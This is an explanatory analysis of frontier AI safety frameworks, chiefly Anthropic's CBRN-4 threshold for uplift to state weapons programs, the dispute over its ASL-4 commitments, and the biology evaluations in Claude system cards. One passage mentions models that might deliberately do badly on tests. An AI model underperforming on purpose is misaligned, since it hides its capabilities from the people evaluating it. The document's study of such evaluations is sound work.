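# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind placed state-program uplift in their safety framework tiers

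## Capability tiers and the actors they refer to

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out the safeguards it will have in place if one of its models becomes able to do certain dangerous things. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A capability threshold is a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards, and the usual example is the ability to help make a biological weapon. The safeguards are mostly limits on what users can get out of the model and security against theft of the model itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish such a framework, and each sorts weapons help into tiers. Every tier assumes some kind of recipient, whether an amateur, a trained expert or a government program.

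METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies committed to writing one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more made the same commitment later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of those frameworks include capability thresholds.

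Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both provisions, which METR reprints, let the company decide what the thresholds are.

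The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, provided it had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones. A rule-out is a developer's judgment that a model has not reached a threshold, and it allows the developer to release the model under its ordinary safeguards.

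Most companies have settled on capability as a compromise basis for their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body to which all three companies belong, discusses the alternatives. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The likelihood and severity of an attack are more directly relevant, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Because a capability threshold describes a model's ability to help someone, the company has to decide whom it has in mind.

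### The three frameworks

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2023 the term covered both models and safeguards. From October 2024 it meant only a tier of safeguards, which a separate capability threshold would trigger. A February 2026 rewrite loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. The central table in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each threshold, the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still uses the term ASL for protections already in use.

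OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. High covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never deploys it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses critical capability levels (CCLs) to mark where a model could enable severe harm if it had no mitigations. In April 2026 it added lower tracked capability levels (TCLs) for significant but not severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation for a model at either level. At a CCL, the company must also produce a safety case, an argument that others can examine for why the remaining risk is acceptable.

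The dates below come from Anthropic's version history, the version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Framework | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, September 19, 2023 | 2.0, October 15, 2024; 2.1, March 31, 2025; 2.2, May 14, 2025; 3.0, February 24, 2026; 3.1, April 2, 2026; 3.2, April 29, 2026; 3.3, May 26, 2026; 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
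| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 18, 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 17, 2024 | 2.0, February 4, 2025; 3.0, September 22, 2025; 3.1, April 17, 2026 |

Anthropic has issued five versions of its framework in 2026, so a threshold cited without a version number may well be out of date. According to the changelog, though, only version 3.3 has changed one of the weapons thresholds since the February rewrite. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2.

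OpenAI's text has been stable for longer, but that may soon change. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated August 18, announced that the company would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May is a separate document explaining how the company's practices correspond to legal requirements, and OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation.

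### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do with an AI model, compared with a stated baseline without it. The claim "this model gives uplift for biological weapons" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies the actor, the task and the resources the actor would have without the model.

A model that answers biology questions about as well as a good university textbook might be a large help to someone with no training, but it is almost no use to a working microbiologist. A company that tested the same model only with experts would reach the opposite conclusion from one that tested it only with beginners.

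The task also matters, because developing and using a weapon involves several stages, from the first idea to acquiring materials, production and release, and a model can help with one stage but not the next. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles, such as access to a laboratory. A high score on written questions is some evidence of what a model knows, but much weaker evidence that anybody could produce a weapon with it.

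The companies use different baselines. In 2025 Anthropic compared a novice who had full access to the model with one who had the online resources of 2023. For novices, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, while Amazon and Meta compare with whatever else is available at the time of the test.

A fixed baseline year, such as 2021, would catch a gradual increase in risk that a moving baseline would miss. Suppose a company releases a model every spring, and each gives a novice slightly more help than the last. Each release adds little compared with what was on the market the day before, but by the fifth the novice may be far more dangerous than at the start. The Forum also gives the opposing argument that the surrounding risks change over time, so comparison with an ever more distant year may become too rigid to be useful.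 It treats the question as open.

Even with a fixed baseline, other companies' models can affect the later choice of safeguards. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add less danger. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risk landscape has changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. A model can therefore count as dangerous by the 2021 standard and still face a lighter requirement because of what competitors did in 2026.

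The Forum's members all describe the amount of uplift in their thresholds with an adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they have no shared definition of any of these words. Two companies could therefore run the same tests on the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Skill, resources, novelty and scale

Thresholds for help with weapons differ in the actor's skill, from no scientific background to a doctorate in the relevant field, and in the actor's resources (money, staff, equipment and time). They also differ in whether the weapon agent is known or new, and in the scale of harm, from a local attack to a catastrophe.

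Skill and resources are separate, though they often occur together because rich programs tend to hire experts. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 assessment for novices had funding and up to a year, but started with no specialist knowledge. A lone scientist with a doctorate but no money would want quite different kinds of help from a model.

In Microsoft's framework, which METR excerpts, the actor's skill trades off against the threat's novelty. A model reaches the "high" level if it gives meaningful help to an expert working on a new threat, or to someone with a general science education working on a known one. Unlike Microsoft, Meta also considers resources. It lists a well-resourced group of skilled people producing a high-impact agent separately from a group with extensive resources developing a new one. Google DeepMind's two levels for weapons uplift are the clearest example of tiers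 separated by scale of harm, because the actors stay the same and only the severity of the outcome changes.

"State program" is shorthand for a position on the first two of the four dimensions. It usually means expert staff and more money than a private group could raise, though a poor government's program may have less of both than a wealthy private organization. A government program also has some advantages that the four dimensions leave out. For example, it does not need a model's help to avoid detection by its own police.

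State-program uplift, meaning help that improves a weapons program run or backed by a government, also need not involve a new agent. A government laboratory that has worked for years on an agent known for decades might use a model to find the causes of delay in its process, and finish in one year instead of three. Novel-agent design, in turn, need not involve a state. Four trained biologists with private money might use a model to design an agent that has never existed. A threshold that covers only new agents would miss the laboratory, and one that covers only state programs would miss the biologists. The two conditions can coincide when a government sets out to build something new, which may be why people tend to treat them as one.

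The Frontier Model Forum comes close to doing so. Its brief describes a higher threshold for skilled actors, "potentially housed in small groups or moderately-resourced state programs", who make a novel or highly dangerous weapon. This groups private experts with governments, and new agents with those that are only highly dangerous. The brief cites Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for this threshold, but the thresholds it reprints for those companies don't mention states.

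### States as users and as thieves

A framework can treat a state as a user whose scientists question the model through an ordinary product, perhaps under false names. It can also treat a state as a thief that copies the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The companies recognize two routes to misuse: use of a deployed model and theft of its weights. Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm done with the capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models", where exfiltrated means that the weights were stolen. Anthropic asks developers to show that attackers will not become much more dangerous through either "usage of product surfaces" or "theft of model weights". For automated research, it says explicitly that these users include teams backed by top-tier states.

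Defenses against misuse by users have little in common with defenses against theft of the model's weights. To limit misuse, a company can train the model to refuse, filter its answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These measures help little once the weights are stolen, because whoever holds them may be able to remove the safeguards. A state that steals the weights can also use the model without anyone monitoring it. Preventing theft depends on the security of the company's computers and the reliability of its staff, which developers often grade on a scale of security levels from the research organization RAND.

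So a framework's mention of states may have nothing to do with weapons uplift. A company can design its security to keep out foreign intelligence services and still define its weapons threshold by what an amateur could do. The actor who gains most from a model's help may also be poorly equipped to steal its weights. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in recommending a security level for models that help with weapons. It expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most, and thinks they are unlikely to make a serious attempt to steal the weights. By contrast, it notes that well-resourced states might want models that help with cyberattacks.

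## Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programs, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 but did not set a threshold for helping government weapons programs until March 2025. Before then, it wrote about states mainly as actors that might steal its models, and left the question of helping their weapons programs to later versions.

### Non-state attackers first

In version 1.0, Anthropic placed a model at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model might raise the risk by spreading dangerous capabilities to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic measured the increase against what people could already learn from sources such as search engines and textbooks.

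This definition isn't restricted to amateurs, so a model that helped a government laboratory devise a new method of attack would seem to qualify. But Anthropic expected AI to increase the risk "from use by non-state attackers" first. In a footnote, it said the term covered hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, but excluded about ten non-state groups that had the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic wrote that it would consider "at higher ASLs" how to avoid making those groups, and states themselves, more destructive.

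Anthropic sorted attackers by resources as well as legal status, putting a private group with a government's money in the same category as a government. This makes sense if the question is how much the group could already do without a model. Anthropic did not name the ten groups or explain why it expected other attackers to benefit before states did.

Anthropic had deferred the problem to levels above ASL-3, which it had not yet defined. For ASL-4 it offered "an early guess". For misuse, the guess was that AI would be the main cause of national security risk in an important field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas at ASL-3 it would only be a significant contributor. A "related criterion" was that deploying an ASL-4 system without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.

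Both criteria would have been hard to use as thresholds, especially the one about national security. Whether AI is the main source of risk in an area depends on how everyone is using it, which a company can't learn by testing one model before release. Anthropic's example was that security professionals talking about cybersecurity would mainly mean attacks involving AI. By the time anyone could observe that, the damage would be well under way. A company could come closer to estimating the death toll in advance. That toll is also about a thousand times the one in Anthropic's general definition of a catastrophe, so in 2023 ASL-3 and ASL-4 differed partly in scale.

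Neither criterion depends on who gets the help. A terrorist group that could kill millions with a model's assistance would meet the second criterion, as a government would. States appear in the sketch of ASL-4 mostly in connection with security, since Anthropic thought stealing such a model should be prohibitively expensive even for them.

Anthropic warned that its descriptions of higher levels would probably "bear little resemblance to the final version". This proved correct for weapons, as the threshold it wrote in 2025 includes neither a death toll nor a reference to AI's share of national security risk.

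### A single weapons threshold in version 2.0

The October 2024 rewrite, which separated capability thresholds from the safeguards they trigger, had one weapons threshold. A model would reach that threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background.

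The summary table and the appendix of that version differ slightly. The table describes a novice who creates or obtains a weapon "and" deploys it. The appendix describes a model that helps with obtaining, producing "or" deploying one, so help with production alone would be enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Besides the public wording, it kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

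This threshold was narrower than the ASL-3 of 2023. The text no longer mentioned lower costs or new methods of attack, and so no longer covered expert users. A model that was no use to novices but could save a government laboratory two years of work would arguably have reached ASL-3 under version 1.0, because it lowered the cost of a weapon. Under version 2.0 it would have reached no weapons threshold. Anthropic's assessors also had to argue that they had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk, which offered some protection in such a case, but this general duty was much weaker than a threshold with safeguards attached.

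Anthropic wrote that it was "currently working on defining" the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. It promised to assess any model that reached the ASL-3 thresholds against the ASL-4 ones before deploying it, though it cautioned that the new thresholds might not cover every risk.

A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's practice of not specifying ASL-4 until it had reached ASL-3. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he called this "a wise decision", because even ASL-3 had been hard to work out in detail and the company wanted as much time as possible. He thought Anthropic might well reach ASL-3 in 2025. In discussing the difficulties of ASL-4, he talked mostly about models that might deliberately do badly on tests, and hardly at all about weapons programs. He said the bad actors would be human at ASL-3 and probably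 both humans and models at ASL-4.

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Amodei, by contrast, said Anthropic would not specify ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, and he presented waiting as an advantage.

### The wording of CBRN-4

Version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, added a threshold for state programs. Anthropic renamed the novice threshold CBRN-3, kept its wording, and created CBRN-4, which a model would reach if it could "substantially uplift" the CBRN development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic wrote that a model might do this by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers.

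The words "such as" introduce the list, so the routes are examples. A model could reach CBRN-4 by any one of them, or perhaps by some other kind of help. It would not have to invent anything. A government laboratory that uses a model to finish work on a long-known agent in one year instead of three fits the route of faster existing processes. A program that uses a model to get past a step that has stopped its scientists for years fits the route of lower technical barriers.

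The three routes closely resemble the three ways of raising risk in the 2023 definition of ASL-3: new methods of attack, lower costs and the spread of capabilities. Anthropic does not mention a connection. Together, though, the two revisions divided the old ASL-3 by recipient. Basic help for novices stayed at that level, and the more advanced help that version 2.0 had left out came back one level higher, for states.

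Anthropic attaches no number to "substantially", which is normal for these frameworks, and does not define "moderately resourced". The closest thing to a definition is in a footnote about techniques that outsiders might use to get better results from a model. There Anthropic treats a technique as available to a "moderately resourced group" if it needs no confidential information and no large amount of custom infrastructure. That is little help with a state weapons program, which may well have both the information and the infrastructure.

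The phrase also leaves out the best-resourced programs. Anthropic may have thought these programs had the least to gain, but it did not explain the choice. CBRN-4 covers only the development of weapons, whereas the novice threshold also covers their use. A model that helped a government use a weapon it already had would therefore fall outside CBRN-4's wording, however dangerous the help.

If Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3, the novice threshold, for a model, it had to apply ASL-3 safeguards and also rule out CBRN-4. It ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had issued version 2.2 eight days before that model's release, changing only which insiders its security had to withstand and leaving the wording of both weapons thresholds the same.

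### The state as recipient and as standard

The summary table contains only the headline version of CBRN-4. In an appendix of detailed definitions, Anthropic repeated that version and said it "currently" defined the threshold as the ability to enable a team with "skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" to "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team".

The definition changes more than the level of detail.

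| | Headline | Appendix definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | A moderately resourced state program with expert teams | A team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological |
| Amount of help | Substantial uplift | Enough to approximate a world-class team |
| Role of the state | It receives the help | It sets the standard that the team reaches |

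Although the headline refers to helping a government, the definition describes a model that helps a small team of junior scientists become comparable to a government program. The team could work for a state, but it could equally be a private group or a terrorist organization that had recruited some biologists.

The two can be reconciled if Anthropic pictured a moderately resourced state program as one staffed by people at about the level of a new PhD, and a world-class program as one that belongs to a richer or more experienced state. CBRN-4 would then describe a moderately resourced state catching up with a world-class one, so a state would be both the recipient of the uplift and the standard for measuring it. The parenthesis about "relevant expert teams" in the headline gives this reading some support. If that is what Anthropic meant, though, it left the government and its resources out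 of the definition.

The difference matters because some kinds of help meet only one version. A model that cuts years off the work of experienced senior scientists in a government program gives substantial uplift to a state program, so it meets the headline. But the same model may be unable to bring a team of recent graduates close to world-class level, and it would then fail the definition. A model that brings four private biologists close to the level of the best state programs meets the definition but not the headline, because it has not helped a state program.

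A model that helped a state's nuclear program would also meet the CBRN-4 headline. The definition doesn't cover this case, because it mentions only biologists and a bioweapons team. A reader who relied on the definition alone would conclude that CBRN-4 had no test for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The headline and the definition also require different amounts of help. A state program could improve a great deal and still fall far short of the best in the world. For a biological program of that kind, the headline is easier to meet than the definition, so a company that applied only the definition could rule out CBRN-4 while its model was giving a government substantial help.

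Anthropic did not state which version takes priority. It called the table a summary of thresholds that appear "in full" in the appendix, and the words "we currently define this as" suggest that the definition should be applied. On that reading, CBRN-4 was a threshold for skilled teams reaching a state's level, and the common description of it as a threshold for state programs fits only the headline.

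There may have been a practical reason for the definition. A company can recruit people with new doctorates and see what they do with a model, but it can't recruit a foreign weapons program. Comparing those recruits with a world-class bioweapons team is harder because no such team is available, so someone with relevant experience has to judge what one could do.

The definition also lacks the baseline, funding and time limit that Anthropic specified for novices. The baseline year was probably the same, because a footnote to CBRN-3 describes the whole policy as measuring risk relative to the world in 2023. But with no time limit, the definition covers both a team that takes one year to approach the level of a state program and one that takes ten, although the two pose different dangers.

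### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained the novice threshold in the table. A model that reached this threshold "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this kind of damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate. Version 2.0 includes the same explanation.

The corresponding passage for CBRN-4 is two sentences long. Anthropic writes that it expects the threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards and plans to describe them in a future update. It does not explain why helping state programs is dangerous, or why such help calls for stronger protection than help to novices.

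Anthropic did not give a rationale for the new weapons threshold in its announcements either. On its page of policy updates, it introduced version 2.1 as "minor updates" that clarified which thresholds needed more than ASL-3 safeguards. It described the weapons threshold there in a single sentence and used much the same sentence in the policy's changelog. The policy also contains a general account of how Anthropic chose which capabilities to prioritize. Anthropic drew on commissioned research, public research, experts, forecasters, other companies and internal discussions, but the account does not include any advice it received about states.

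Anthropic came closest to giving a reason in its security rules. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 did not require ASL-3 security to stop state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic explained that further testing should confirm that the model would not "meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The exemption also covered about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, apparently the same category that the 2023 footnote had set aside. Anthropic evidently believed that a model able to help a novice make a known weapon would be of little use to a government, which could already make one.

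This argument gives a sensible reason to expect help to states to come later, since a model has to be more capable to help an expert program. It does not show that such help is worse, so someone could accept it completely and still think that CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 deserved the same limits on what users can get from a model. The argument also supports stronger security, because states have more reason to steal a model that is useful to them.

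Amodei had offered a fuller explanation in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in April 2024. He said that, for misuse, ASL-4 would be about greatly increasing the capability of state-level actors, which was "much harder than enabling random people". He worried that North Korea, China or Russia could gain a substantial geopolitical advantage from AI in various military areas. That is a reason to be concerned about states in particular, not just to expect the problem later. But he was talking about military power generally, almost a year before CBRN-4 existed, and few people would call China's or Russia's military programs "moderately resourced". Anthropic also did not put the argument into the policy.

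The reason for CBRN-3 fits the headline of CBRN-4 poorly, because there are few states and the ones in question already have weapons programs. The definition of CBRN-4 is a rather good fit. The world has far more teams of new PhD biologists than world-class bioweapons programs, so a model that raised those teams to the level of those programs would greatly increase the number of groups capable of the worst attacks. Anthropic did not make this argument, which would have made the threshold easier to understand but less obviously about states.

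### The dispute over defining ASL-4

Version 2.1 also ended Anthropic's 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic had said it would define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, which it took to mean before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. Elsewhere it promised to define ASL-4 capabilities and develop tests for early warning signs.

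Anthropic wrote in the changelog of version 2.1 that it had dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the old approach would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The reason is more convincing for automated AI research, where the AI R&D-4 threshold required only ASL-3 security, plus a written argument that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. For weapons, Anthropic had just created two thresholds in order of severity, numbered 3 and 4, and matched them to ASL-3 and ASL-4. Defining tests for the second before reaching the first would not obviously have added complexity.

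Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, about seven weeks after version 2.1 took effect. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of abandoning the 2023 promise. He wrote that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic was already treating a model as ASL-3.

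An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment stress-testing at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, called the charge "false" when it spread to an online forum. He pointed to CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and said Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release. CBRN-4 was a good example, but AI R&D-4 was a poor one because it did not require ASL-4 safeguards.

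The two sides partly meant different things by "defining ASL-4", which can mean describing the dangerous capability, designing the tests for it, or specifying the safeguards it would require. Anthropic had described the capability, so it was wrong to say that ASL-4 had no definition of any kind. It had run tests but had not set them out in the policy in advance, although the 2023 text required this. Obsolete stood by the charge on this point after hearing from the company, and Anthropic concedes it in its changelog. Anthropic had not specified the safeguards at all.

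It is less clear whether the 2023 promise covered the safeguards. Its detailed versions mention only capabilities and evaluations, but Anthropic explained in a footnote to the same document that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures. Anyone who took the footnote literally would have expected a definition of ASL-4 to include those measures.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested as a possible defense that Claude Opus 4 might not technically have reached ASL-3, because Anthropic had called its use of ASL-3 safeguards precautionary and provisional and had not determined that the model had definitely passed the threshold. This defense would be weak under the 2023 text, where the deadline depended on a model triggering the evaluations. Anthropic had designed those to trigger before a model became as dangerous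 as the level described.

However, Anthropic kept the promises it made in version 2.0, in October 2024, to write thresholds for ASL-4 and to check any ASL-3 model against them before deployment. It wrote CBRN-4 in March 2025 and did the check in May. The complaint is therefore mainly about Anthropic replacing an earlier promise with a weaker one, and about how openly it did so.

The evidence on Anthropic's openness is mixed. In the changelog at the end of version 2.1, Anthropic states plainly that it was dropping the commitment and explains why, but its website summary mentions only the replacement commitment. Obsolete corrected its article to acknowledge that a linked document did discuss the change. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could alter the policy at any time, saying that changes needed approval from its board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside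 body meant to hold the company accountable. Lovely replied that Anthropic had designed this process itself and that nobody outside the company could enforce the result.

The criticism continued in 2026, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient" and had not been proactive enough about ASL-4. He considered it more honest to abandon a commitment openly than to change the policy silently just before a release. "Silently" overstates what happened with version 2.1, which had a changelog, but a reader who checked only the website would have missed the change.

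In version 2.1, Anthropic also promised that before training or deploying any model that reached a threshold, it would describe the safeguards required at that threshold. It could leave the ASL-4 safeguards unwritten without breaking this promise as long as it could rule out CBRN-4 for every new model. Version 2.2, which remained in force until the rewrite of February 2026, still referred readers to "a future update" for those safeguards.

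## How Anthropic tested Claude models against the state-program threshold

Anthropic released eight Claude models while CBRN-4 was in force and decided each time that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards. It published its evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In May 2025 it said its models were far from the threshold, but by November it acknowledged that the case for ruling out CBRN-4 was less clear than it would like.

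No single test could determine whether a model had reached the CBRN-4 threshold. According to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, one team tested the model and wrote a report, another team criticized the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, for which Anthropic chose a task that a model would probably have to manage before it could help a state program, and set a score below which it would conclude that the model was not yet capable enough. A higher score meant only that the test could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic then called the test saturated.

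### The tests for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic divided its biology tests for Claude Opus 4 between the two thresholds. For CBRN-3, the novice threshold, it ran a planning trial with human participants, had biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte question the model, and gave the model long virology tasks and several sets of written questions. For CBRN-4, the state-program threshold, it used a set of "creative biology" questions, six short computational biology tasks and a separate round of red-teaming, in which a specialist tries to get dangerous help from the model.

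The biosecurity organization SecureBio wrote the creative biology questions, which are about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Anthropic considered them a weak proxy for developing new weapons, but one that revealed little dangerous information. The test had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic decided to treat a score level with that of its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 as weak evidence for ruling out CBRN-4. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. Both were far above the 0.10 that SecureBio's researchers expected from human experts. Anthropic did not count this test as a strong rule-out, warning that gradual improvement could hide the crossing of a threshold if it only compared each model with the one before.

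Anthropic developed the computational biology tasks with the AI company Faculty. They required multi-step analysis and design using specialist software and large databases. A score below a task's lower bound meant the model clearly could not do the task, and a score above its upper bound meant it could. Opus 4 scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks, and many of its answers on the other two scored above that bound. Anthropic noted that models could sometimes find an answer in the published literature, so a high score did not always show skill at analysis. It concluded that Opus 4 was still "substantially far away" from speeding up this kind of work.

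For the red-teaming, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning versions of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained without its usual safeguards. Anthropic asked for a detailed report on whether the model would help experts develop new biological threats, rather than setting a fixed pass mark. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place, but thought it was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree.

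Two of the three conclusions therefore depended on Sonnet 3.7 being far from the threshold. Anthropic had released that model in February 2025, a month before CBRN-4 existed. The card's main evidence about Sonnet 3.7 is that it failed the same four computational tasks.

Anthropic had a much better test for uplift to novices (CBRN-3) than for uplift to state programs (CBRN-4). In the novice test, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with the model or with only basic internet resources. Anthropic had estimated from a threat analysis that the risk would stay acceptable with uplift of up to 2.8 times. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% and the control group 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times, and Anthropic judged this close enough to the limit that it could not rule out CBRN-3. For CBRN-4, Anthropic reported no controlled trial in the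 system card and gave no estimate of how much help to a state would be too much.

### Later models and new tests

The figures below come from each model's system card. They leave out Claude Haiku 4.5, and also Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4 and found less capable.

| Model | Creative biology score | Computational tasks below the lower bound | CBRN-4 tests involving people | Anthropic's wording |
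|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0.45 | 4 of 6 | One expert red-teamer | "significantly far away" |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 0.48 | 4 of 6 | None | "well below" |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 0.48 | 3 of 6 | None | "confidently rule out" |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0.52 | 3 of 6 | Virology trial, one expert red-teamer, government red-teaming | "less clear" than Anthropic would like |
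| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.60 | 0 of 6 | Two trials, over a dozen red-teamers, government red-teaming | "less clear", with a narrowing margin |
| Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.59 | 3 of 6 | None | No more uplift than Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic treated Opus 4.1 as a small improvement on Opus 4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company ran only automated tests on the new model and relied on the outside assessments of Opus 4. This was reasonable because Opus 4.1 did about as well as Opus 4 on both CBRN-4 tests.

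Anthropic made its strongest claim in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, where it said it had "confidently" ruled out ASL-4 capabilities in every domain, but the evidence it gave did not justify that word. It again tested without human participants, and for CBRN-4 it relied on the computational biology tasks. It counted an average score below the lower bound as evidence for a rule-out, but Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below that bound on only three tasks. For two of the others, Anthropic reported that the averages were below the upper bound, which is much weaker evidence. It also wrote that the model was "trending towards" being able to speed up work related to pathogen design.

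Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* includes automated biology tests for ASL-4. But Anthropic found so little weapons risk in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, that it released the model under ASL-2, according to the announcement reprinted in CMSWire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Haiku 4.5*.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic again used human participants, in a new virology trial. PhD-level scientists wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, using either the model or only the internet. Anthropic had registered two results in advance as important signals of increasing capability: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The scientists who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group and averaged 5.8 critical failures. Anthropic also reported that scores were 1.82 times the control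 group's with Opus 4 and 1.32 times with Sonnet 3.7, both earlier models, although the Opus 4 card had not mentioned this trial.

The result of 1.97 was just under the limit of 2. Judging by these figures, the group with the model needed a score of about 0.68 to double the control group's, and it scored 0.67. In the novice trial for Opus 4, each group's score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Anthropic had refused to rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4 when the result was 2.53 times against a limit of 2.8, yet it ruled out CBRN-4 here with a much smaller gap.

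One defense of this is that Anthropic called its limits "highly conservative", because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and the scientists with Opus 4.5 still averaged almost six critical failures. Opus 4 had also done well on several other tests for novices. But some of the other evidence about Opus 4.5 was worrying too. The model scored 0.73 on a set of basic bioinformatics tasks, where experts with relevant PhDs scored 0.62. Anthropic considered this lead modest, but it could no longer argue that the model was unlikely to reach CBRN-4 because it couldn't speed up experts at basic biology. The expert red-teamer also found that Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, produced some creative ideas for biological threats that seemed credible. Anthropic described this as a preliminary early warning sign and planned more tests.

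The card for Opus 4.5 contains two incompatible descriptions of how close the model was to the CBRN-4 threshold. In the conclusions, Anthropic wrote that the rule-out was less clear than it would like and that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible". About a hundred pages later, it wrote that current models were "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. The later passage is almost the same as one in the cards for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic may have forgotten to update it. In the same passage of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic described models only as "short of" the threshold.

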